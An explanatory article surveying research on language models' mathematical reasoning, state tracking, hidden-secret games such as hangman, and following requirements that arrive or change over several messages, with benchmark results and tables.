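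Training on checkable answers fixed more of these errors. Cobbe and colleagues had already used the idea in a limited way. They had a model attempt each problem 100 times, marked each attempt by its final answer alone, and trained a second network to pick out the attempts likely to be right. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models also marks attempts by their final answers, but it uses the marks to train the model that writes the solutions. In 2021 a solution that went wrong early usually stayed wrong, because the model had not been trained to go back and correct it. Under the newer training, an attempt earns full marks if the model corrects its mistake and reaches the right answer, so checking and backtracking become more common.

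Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that grading solutions by their final answer sometimes rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right number. Errors in plain arithmetic now have a simpler remedy, since a model with access to code can write `1248*3*17-6352` and let a computer work it out.

### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Binder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that only a few years ago people mocked these models for unreliable multiplication. By late 2024, the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks barely distinguished between the best models. The research group Epoch AI therefore built FrontierMath from unpublished problems, and in July 2025 added a harder section, Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4 by doing a few weeks of research and reducing the result to one answer that a program can check.

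When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI warned at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

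The two scores come from slightly different versions of the exam. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision in June 2026 that corrected 12 problems and dropped seven, leaving 43. No plausible adjustment for this would change the conclusion. In Epoch AI's standard set-up, the model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens on one problem, which is generous compared with a chat window.

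Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, releasing the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

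Lean's users certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proven never to accept a false one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed a further check, as did a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines.

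*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account that the proof came from months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance, which makes it the product of a conversation of sorts. The magazine contrasted it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Evidently, a good deal of research mathematics can now be done without a human partner during the work.

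AI performance is less predictable on the hardest problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing per problem and no human help. A solution had to be a complete Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

### The same model in an ordinary chat

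The FrontierMath problems and the Riemann hypothesis are fully stated at the outset, the model can use a great deal of computation to work on them, and software checks the result. The conference organiser, by contrast, may ask a question that contains a mistake and get a quick reply from a model with its reasoning turned down.

Models have become better at answering without written reasoning, but these answers are still much weaker than those with it. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, could solve about half of the problems that take a person three and a half minutes. That is enough for most household arithmetic, but it is a small part of what the same model could do when allowed to write out its steps. Greenblatt also found that recent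 models, unlike those of 2022, did somewhat better when meaningless filler came before the answer, so Wei and colleagues' finding that dots did not help no longer holds for every model.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by Apple researchers, showed that adding irrelevant details to GSM8K problems made models less accurate. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%, and by less than 20% for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study.

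Good conversational habits, and not only weak mathematics, could lead a model to this wrong answer. The small kiwis are a trap in a school exam, but someone who mentions them in a conversation probably has a reason, and may well want them left out. In a chat, it might be sensible to ask whether to count them.

The errors reported in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) are harder to excuse in this way. *MATH-Perturb* changed 279 of the hardest MATH problems just enough that the usual method no longer worked. o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, and models' errors often came from applying the familiar method anyway. Models have improved greatly since, and they can't pass Tier 4 by recalling old solutions, because its problems were new and mostly private. But a high score on new problems doesn't directly measure whether a model can detect a change to a familiar-looking one, and the size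 of this effect in the models of late 2026 is uncertain.

False premises are the more worrying case, because the user may never find out that the premise was false. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered problems from that year's competitions to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement and produced a "proof" 29% of the time. Prompting and extra training reduced this considerably but didn't eliminate it. The result is more than a year old, and the false statements would fool many mathematicians at first glance, so the rate for everyday sums is probably much lower.

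Lean would have rejected every one of those proofs, but it wouldn't catch the organiser's mistake if she typed $6352 when her receipt shows $5352. The subtraction would be correct, but the answer would still be $1000 out. A person in the accounts office might remember the invoice, whereas a model can only catch the mistake if its context includes the receipt or something else that contradicts her figure.

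### What a solver can and cannot add

Many conversations about numbers end in a choice among a large set of combinations. In Lin and colleagues' assignment task, for example, there are 40,320 ways to give eight papers to eight reviewers, one each. A person or a language model comparing them in prose will probably miss the best one, but a solver finds it almost instantly. Using a solver therefore helps when the model has gathered the right facts and only the search remains. A solver helped DeepSeek-V3.2 divide up jobs in this way, but the model also has to use the solver's answer, which GPT-5.1 did not.

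The solver works only with the facts and wishes it receives. The traveller in the earlier example would give up a sea view to avoid an early start. Here, a sea view is worth $100 to her and a later departure $200, but the assistant has asked only about the view. The last two columns show each package's value to her minus its price, first according to the assistant's understanding of her wishes and then according to her actual wishes.

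| Package | Price | Sea view | Departure | Assistant's version | Her real wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | Yes | 5 a.m. | −800 | −800 |
| B | $940 | No | 10 a.m. | −940 | −740 |
| C | $1,080 | Yes | 10 a.m. | −980 | −780 |

The solver correctly picks A, which best fits the wishes it received but is the worst of the three packages for her. A faster solver or a stronger mathematician would also pick A, because nobody can derive the missing $200 from the prices or the timetable.

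A solver can still help the assistant choose what to ask. If the assistant includes departure time as an unknown, a few more runs will show that A stops being the best choice once a later start is worth more than $140 to the traveller. That makes "Would you mind leaving at five?" a much better question than "Any other preferences?" But the assistant has to think of departure time itself, because a solver only works with the unknowns it is given.

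## Keeping track of a changing situation

The prices and departure times in that example stayed the same throughout the conversation. In other conversations the situation changes while people talk about it: two wedding guests swap tables, or a warehouse worker reports which parts have left the shelf. *State tracking* then consists of one operation repeated for every event:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the latest event, sₜ₋₁ is the situation just before it, sₜ is the situation just after it, and f is the rule that turns one into the other. Researchers often test this with objects in boxes:

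| Event | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |
| Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | empty | clock, peach, watch, apple |

A model can find the clock just by reading, because the opening description puts it in Box 2 and no later event involves it. No sentence puts the peach in Box 2, so to find it the model has to combine the opening description with the last event. It can do this inside the network before it writes anything, or it can write out the contents of every box after each event. Once it has written the last row of the table, it can find the peach by reading too. The state tracker in older dialogue systems kept a similar written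 record, but only of what the customer wanted.

### Fixed layers and long sequences

Computing the answer inside a transformer is difficult because information flows only upwards through the layers as it reads. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) that each state that depends on the previous one has to sit in a higher layer. An 80-layer network that used one layer per event would run out of layers after 80 events.

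Models can lose track of a situation after only two steps. Mozer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken his fishing pole and driven to the bank. It gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when they then asked about a cash machine, it replied that Fred was very likely to find one there. According to them, such errors occur because the network interprets "bank" as "river bank" only in its deeper layers, and the lower layers can't use that interpretation when they process the next words. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

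A network can, however, combine events before working out their effect on the starting order. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and swapping the last two then gives BCA. Together the two swaps move the first cup to the end, whatever order the cups started in. A network can therefore combine events 1 and 2, and events 3 and 4, in the same layer, then combine the two results in the next. Each layer doubles the number of events covered, so 1,000 events need about 10 layers and 64,000 need 16. The depth still has to grow with the length of the sequence, but very slowly.

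Some problems provably can't be solved at every length with a fixed number of layers, whatever the method. For others, that conclusion rests on an assumption. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) brings the results together. A transformer that stores its numbers with fixed precision provably can't tell whether someone has pressed a light switch an odd or an even number of times, once the sequence is long enough. Theorists usually allow a little more precision for longer inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with this extra precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their components can check whether enough inputs are on. That class includes counting switch presses.

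A transformer with a fixed number of layers can track three shuffled objects through sequences of any length, but it probably can't do the same for five or more. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) draws on David Barrington's 1986 proof that tracking five or more shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. Most theorists expect that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it, and if it does, tracking five shuffled objects is one of them.

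A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps, as it can in arithmetic. When it writes down the new state, those words enter at the bottom layer for the next token, so the model can use all its layers again for the next update. This requires extra text for every update, and Mozer and colleagues object that a model shouldn't need written reasoning to remember which kind of bank Fred went to.

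Writing out the steps helps only if the model can carry out each one correctly. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar tested this with models from 2024 in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025). In each problem, three people in a line swapped places up to ten times, and the model had to say whether one person was to the left or right of another afterward. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time when it answered at once, no better than guessing, and 84% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. GPT-3.5 was right only 47% of the time even with written reasoning. GPT-4o was almost always right either way, but a fixed number of layers can easily track ten swaps of three people.

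### From box contents to stories

The first experiments on trained models tested whether any record of the situation exists inside them. In 2021 Belinda Li and others looked for one with *probes*, simple classifiers meant to read a fact, such as whether a box is empty, from the network's internal numbers. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that the probes succeeded, even though the text often left the fact unstated. For example, a text might say that someone took the key out of a box that contained only a key, without saying that the box was then empty. The paper adds that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later showed that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases.

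In 2023 Kim and Schuster introduced a stricter test with seven boxes. The model reads a list of the boxes' contents, then a series of events, and has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". According to Drożdż and Heilbron, models trained on text alone failed completely, even with 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, which had also trained on a lot of computer code, was the first to succeed. A follow-up study found the ability in open models with 13 billion parameters after they had trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. Programs are full of variables that change value, so models plausibly learn to track changes better from code than from ordinary prose.

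Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the box test was part of the problem because it reads more like a program than a story. They wrote short narratives in which characters carry up to four objects between places, and asked where one object ended up. A model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people. Invented words and improbable objects made little difference, so the models weren't just guessing where such things usually go.

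The study also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to recall the place unprompted, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for those with three objects. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) stayed close to perfect throughout. The time limits were meant to measure ordinary reading, and people allowed to take notes would surely have done better.

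The difference in what each question requires helps reconcile the two sets of results. A model can usually identify an object's final location by finding the last place the story connects with it. To list what a box contains, a model has to find every object that went in and leave out every one that came out. The small models' success with the stories therefore doesn't show that they keep track of the whole scene as it changes.

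### What happens inside the network

Belinda Li and colleagues trained language models to track shuffles of three and five objects. They then copied some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another to see which layers affected the answer. They found no sign that the models worked through the shuffles one at a time. Some models had learned the pairing method described above, in which each layer doubles the number of consecutive events covered.

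Other models learned to work out in their early layers whether the order was "odd" or "even". Every swap changes one to the other, so counting swaps rules out half the possible orders, 60 of the 120 for five objects. The models used a version of the pairing method to choose among the rest. They tended to be less reliable on long sequences. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although a suitable preliminary training task could steer it towards one or the other.

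This shows that transformers can learn a sound method when trained on it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues used Kim and Schuster's boxes to examine models without such training. They trained two sets of probes on the models' internal state at the last word before the answer. One set read the location of every object, and the other read only whether an object was in the box that the question was about. In CodeLlama 13B, the probes for the whole scene were right less than 30% of the time on objects that the text mentioned (guessing would give about 12%), while those for the single box were right almost 90% of the time (guessing would give about 50%). The model gathered the relevant events only when the question made clear which box mattered, instead of tracking every box as it read, and it did so in parallel rather than applying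 the events in order.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the wording of the test may encourage this. Each event names the object it affects, so the model can search for those names. An event such as "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2" would give it no object names to search for.

Gathering events in parallel works well enough for additions, but not for removals, because the removed object's name stays in the text. The models handled removals by attaching a kind of "removed" tag to the object, which made its name less likely to appear in the answer. The tag was not tied to a particular box. This didn't matter in the original test, where there was only one object of each kind and an object removed from its box was gone altogether. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict three situations in which the models would fail, and wrote 300 examples of each. The last two columns show the share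 of answers in which the model wrongly left the object out.

| Events | Correct answer | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

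The hat case is debatable, because someone who asks for a hat to be taken out of a box that doesn't contain one has probably named the wrong box, and a helpful listener might well remove the hat from Box 3 instead. The pill errors can't be explained this way. When the researchers erased the tag inside the network, the missing pill came back in nearly three-quarters of the failures, which is good evidence that the tag had caused them.

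A model with the same weakness could presumably take milk off Friday's shopping list because the user had cancelled it for Tuesday. But the models tested were open models released in 2023 and 2024 that had to answer without writing any steps, and the larger one almost never made the mistake with the peach. Listing each box's contents after every event should help further, since the model then has to remember each removal only until the next list.

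### StateBench

The study that brings the theory together also introduces StateBench, a test of four kinds of update. Their names come from algebra, but lines of code show the differences more clearly.

| Level | In a program | In a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | x = 4, and x never changes | Ann is in room 4 for her whole stay |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | Ann moves from room 4 to room 2 |
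| Soluble | x = x + 5 | Ann moves five rooms along |
| General | x and y swap values | Ann and Bob swap rooms |

At the two easier levels, the answer is always written somewhere in the text, and the model only has to find the latest value. "Ann moves five rooms along" gives no room number, so the model has to work out her new room from her previous one, which may depend on every earlier move she made. A swap is harder still, because Ann's room then depends on Bob's moves as well.

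To make the levels comparable, the researchers generated each general problem first and then replaced its swaps with simpler updates, without changing the number of variables or the length. The problems have between 8 and 64,000 updates and appear in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms.

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna all did well at the two easier levels, but at the two harder ones their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. None of the models tested was robust even at the soluble level. Two open models with 7 billion parameters did worse, scoring about 90% at the aperiodic level and performing at chance on general problems of any length.

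The paper gives no reasoning settings for the commercial models and doesn't say whether they could run code, which matters because a short program with a loop would solve every one of these problems. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath, was not tested. The results therefore show that some very capable models still fail on long chains of dependent updates in at least one set-up, but not what the best models could do with plenty of reasoning and a Python tool.

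An input of 10,000 tokens contains several hundred updates, far more than most conversations do, though an assistant working through a long project might well reach that number. The researchers also measured how often changing a variable partway through real Python functions from another benchmark could alter the final result. In many functions, a change at nearly every step could alter it, as in StateBench's harder problems, but in many others hardly any step had this effect.

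Some of the difficulty comes from the transformer design. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on problems with up to 256 updates. Transformers learned the easier levels at those lengths but failed by about ten times that length. Gated DeltaNet, a design that carries a running summary from one token to the next, stayed accurate up to 64,000 updates at every level except the general one.

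### Secrets that were never stored

All these tests give the starting situation in the text. In a guessing game, the model is supposed to choose it and keep it hidden. A chat model asked to think of an animal for twenty questions will reply that it has one, but *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that it has usually chosen nothing. Its answers narrow down the animals that would fit, and it picks one only when the player asks for the solution. If the player regenerates that last reply, the animal may be different.

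Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for this using a game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks it to reveal the number. The game is repeated many times, with randomness allowed only in the final answer. The revealed numbers can differ between games, even though the model was in exactly the same state in all of them until it began to answer, so the differences can't come from an earlier choice.

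Researchers can also test a model without asking it to reveal anything. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate copies of the conversation whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model really chooses a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. GPT-4.1 never said yes, so its total was 0. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which said yes most often to 7, had a total of 1.085. That is close to 1, but when the model had only three numbers to choose from, its total was 2.18.

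A player who has no secret can still avoid contradictions by checking each answer against all the previous ones. The benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a twenty-questions game in which the model loses as soon as its answers rule out every word on a list, so a model could win by staying consistent, without ever having picked a word. In practice, models often contradict themselves. In one exchange that Mozer and colleagues published, Gemini 3's fast mode said its number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, and then higher than 70.

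Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. They attribute the contradictions to the model not storing an object, but their control experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they told the model at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it avoided contradictions in only 21% of games, and in 27.5% when it also had the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties. Many of the contradictions must have come from poor comparisons.

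Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot reliably keep a secret such as the word in a game of hangman. Suppose the board shows _ A _ E and the player guesses G. A host who chose "game" has to say yes, and a host who chose "cake" has to say no. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a model with nothing else to go on is equally likely to say yes in both, and it can't always be right for both words. A reasoning model may pick a word while working out its first reply, but this doesn't help if the software deletes that reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues report that the chat products they examined did delete it, and they documented failures at hangman in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

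The remedy is a hidden notepad, a short text that the model can read and rewrite at each turn but the player can't see. To test it, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and made several copies. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that still fitted. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and denied the rest. They ran the same test with the model playing a patient with a hidden illness, an exercise a medical student might use to practise diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

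| Model | Hangman, no notepad | Hangman, notepad | Patient, no notepad | Patient, notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 14 | 56 |

Keeping all of the model's earlier reasoning also worked in most cases, but took about ten times as much text. Four existing memory systems helped little with hangman because they mainly store what appears in the visible conversation, and the secret word never appears there. The notepad worked best when the software required the model to update it every turn. When writing notes was optional, GPT-OSS 120B's best hangman score was 72%.

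A notepad hardly helped Qwen3 32B when it was playing a patient. Without one, its most common mistake in that role was to reveal the diagnosis. Having the secret in the context also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In another of Mozer and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3's thinking mode chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly said that the number was lower than 60. The player then guessed 42, and the model answered "lower" again.

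The medical student may not notice anything wrong, because each answer about a symptom can be plausible by itself even if the simulated patient has no particular illness until the student asks for the diagnosis. A teacher can avoid this by writing the illness into instructions that the student can't see, as testers do with a simulated user's goals.

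## Following requirements that arrive or change over several messages

The teacher writes the illness down once, and it stays the same for the whole exercise. People who use a chat model for their own purposes, by contrast, often begin with an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out information needed to fulfil it. Then they add details, correct themselves, and suggest changes that they later reject. The model has to follow the *active requirements*, the things the user asked for that still hold after these changes and rejections.

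### One instruction in several pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions from existing tests, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction, from the GSM8K collection of school math problems, asks what profit Josh made on a house. The user first asks for Josh's profit, then adds in separate messages that he paid $80,000, that he spent $50,000 on repairs, and that the house's value rose by 150%. The house is then worth $200,000, so the profit is $70,000. A model that answers after the second message has to guess the repair cost and the rise in value.

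Each model also received the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores for the list averaged 95% of those for the original, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, could see the whole instruction and chose the piece that best fitted the model's last reply. Nobody told the models that more information was coming. The scoring favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and keep its best score.

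The study tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3. It used six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries of long sets of documents. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model did worse on every task when the pieces of a request came one at a time. Laban and colleagues summarize the drop as about 90% to 65%, but their detailed scores imply a larger one. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 63%, and across all six tasks the models lost an average of 39% of their single-message scores. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest.

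Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, which allowed the researchers to calculate three measures from the ten scores:

- *Average performance* is the mean.
- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does on a good day.
- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

A model that scores 100 on seven of ten runs of every instruction and 0 on the other three has an average performance of 70, an aptitude of 100, and an unreliability of 100 − 0 = 100. A model that solves the same seven of ten instructions in every run also averages 70, but its average aptitude is 70 and its unreliability is 0.

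The models in the study behaved more like the second. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, so good and bad runs of the same conversation ended about 50 points apart. The way these measures are defined exaggerates the contrast a little. When a task is marked only right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, and three failures produce the same unreliability as five. Still, a second attempt at the same conversation often worked, so the models evidently could still solve most of these problems.

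Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. In a follow-up with 31 longer instructions, its unreliability was 19 points when the whole instruction came in one message, 49 when it was split into two pieces and 71 when it was split into eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, though it fits GPT-4o-mini better.

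They propose four causes. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They rely on their own wrong answers, revising them until the result is bloated. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and lose details from the middle. Their long replies also contain further assumptions, which the models later confuse with what the user said. In Josh's case, a model might assume a sale price after the third message and still use it after the user has supplied the percentage.

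Repeating the requirements improved the models' scores, but not to the level they reached when given everything in a single message. In the *recap* test, the user ended by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listing every piece, and asking it to try again. In the *snowball* test, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with each new one, which improved performance by 15% to 20%. A warning at the start that details would arrive over several messages improved performance by about 1%.

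After a recap, the model has the complete instruction, as it would in a new chat, but it also has the earlier conversation, including its own failed answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much harm those answers do. They first reran the original experiment with five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points when the instruction came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16, and GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19. The problem has therefore shrunk somewhat in newer models, at least in this set-up, which capped replies at 1,000 tokens, leaving little room for reasoning.

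Li and colleagues then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, about half of the failed conversations now succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones failed. Tool calls improved by 22 points, while programming got 13 points worse, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

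They also tried replacing one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. In 76 of 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, at least one such replacement led to a correct result. This probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers had picked conversations that failed and made about six attempts to rescue each, and some might have succeeded on any second try. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 came out the same way every time.

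### Revisions and changes of task

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville added users who correct a figure or move on to another question, which Josh's friend never does. A user looking for a restaurant in New York can *reveal* that she is vegan, *revise* New York to Brooklyn, or *switch* from finding a restaurant to booking one. The researchers work backwards from a task with a known answer, inventing earlier requests and wrong details that the user later replaces. The conversation always ends on the original task, so the original marking scheme still applies.

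In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, so conversations have up to seven messages. The models used their default reasoning settings. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentage correct with the task in one message, then the percentage after the six changes.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Research questions (BrowseComp+) | Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) |
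|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 / 80.5 | 80 / 71 | 65 / 57 | 86 / 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 82 | 75 / 72 | 51 / 40 | 86 / 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 / 78.5 | 76 / 53 | 36 / 15 | 76 / 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 / 82 | 72 / 66 | 49 / 34 | 72 / 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 / 79.5 | 75 / 67 | 50 / 33 | 84 / 0 |

Oddly, GPT-5.5 loses 18.5 points on school arithmetic but only six on repairing real software. The second figure is imprecise, since six points is only three of the 50 repair tasks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern, so at least some models seem to handle changing requests well in programming.

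The zeros on the repair tasks reflect agents that did not finish, so they are weak evidence about whether the agents had understood the final request. Models could make at most 100 tool calls per message, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT-5.1, used them all. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. DeepSeek V3.2, which lost nothing, was allowed 200 calls because it reached the lower limit so often.

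In mathematics, scores fell most when the user switched tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed details, 97% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. Conversation length mattered much less. GPT-5.1 scored 87% in four-message conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% with three more messages that only repeated earlier ones, but 82% when the extra messages made further changes.

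After a switch, the model has to drop some of the earlier information and keep the rest. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each message to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Turning on reasoning made little difference on the changing mathematics tasks, where GPT-5.1 scored 83% without it and 82% with it.

### Four bags or two

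A user can also mention a change and then decide against it, and the model should then carry on as before. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. They ran 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks, each in several versions, with eight models from 2024 to 2026.

In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the user asks for the total cost. Partway through, the user may suggest that the chef bought two bags, then accept or reject that suggestion. The last column gives the average score over all tasks and models.

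| Version | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | $300 | 91.7% |
| Pieces over several messages | $300 | 55.4% |
| Pieces, plus two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 | 51.0% |
| Pieces, plus a change to two bags, accepted | $150 | 49.9% |
| Pieces, plus a change to two bags, rejected | $300 | 47.4% |

Splitting the task lowers the average by 36 points, and including the rejected change lowers it by another eight. The rejected change does nearly as much harm when everything is in a single message, where it lowers the average from 91.7% to 84.2%. So having the rejected number anywhere in the text is enough to cause this confusion, even without a long conversation.

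The wrong answers support this reading. Chen and colleagues found that when a model got a task right in the plain split version but wrong after a rejection, the rejected content appeared somewhere in 60% of the wrong replies. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each does 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user proposed raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

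Four rejected proposals in a row lowered average accuracy for four of the models by 21 points compared with the plain split version. Four rounds of harmless questions lowered it by eight points.

The conversations are rather artificial. A person doing sums for a chef would seldom suggest that the chef had bought a different number of bags and then ask, "Does this alternative make sense?" But someone planning a party might well consider two caterers and reject one, and a model that kept using the rejected caterer's prices would be making the same mistake.

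### The same database score from very different models

Chen and colleagues' set-up may account for part of the fall from 91.7% to 55.4%. In the plain split version, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, about 42%, though all five solved more than 90% when given each task in one message. The five include GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model. Models this different would not normally score within one task of each other, so they may be hitting a common obstacle in the test. Chen and colleagues do not explain the similar scores.

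Lost information is probably not the obstacle, because a manual inspection found that 98.6% of the simulated user's informative messages conveyed what they were supposed to. Intent-Eval has no version that lists all the pieces in one message, but Laban and colleagues' study had one for the same family of database tasks. The best models there solved 80% to 96% of the tasks from the list. A score of 42% isn't a hard ceiling, since extra training raised Gemma's score in the same version of Intent-Eval to 64%. Knowing whether the five models solved the same 45 tasks would help a good deal.

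There is a more definite possible explanation for the results on the tool-call tasks, though none of these studies tests it. One task asks for the areas of three triangular gardens, and the correct answer is three calls to an area calculator. If the user mentions the gardens one at a time, a sensible assistant would calculate each area as it comes up, so its last reply would contain only the third call. Intent-Eval scores only the last reply, so it would apparently mark this one wrong.

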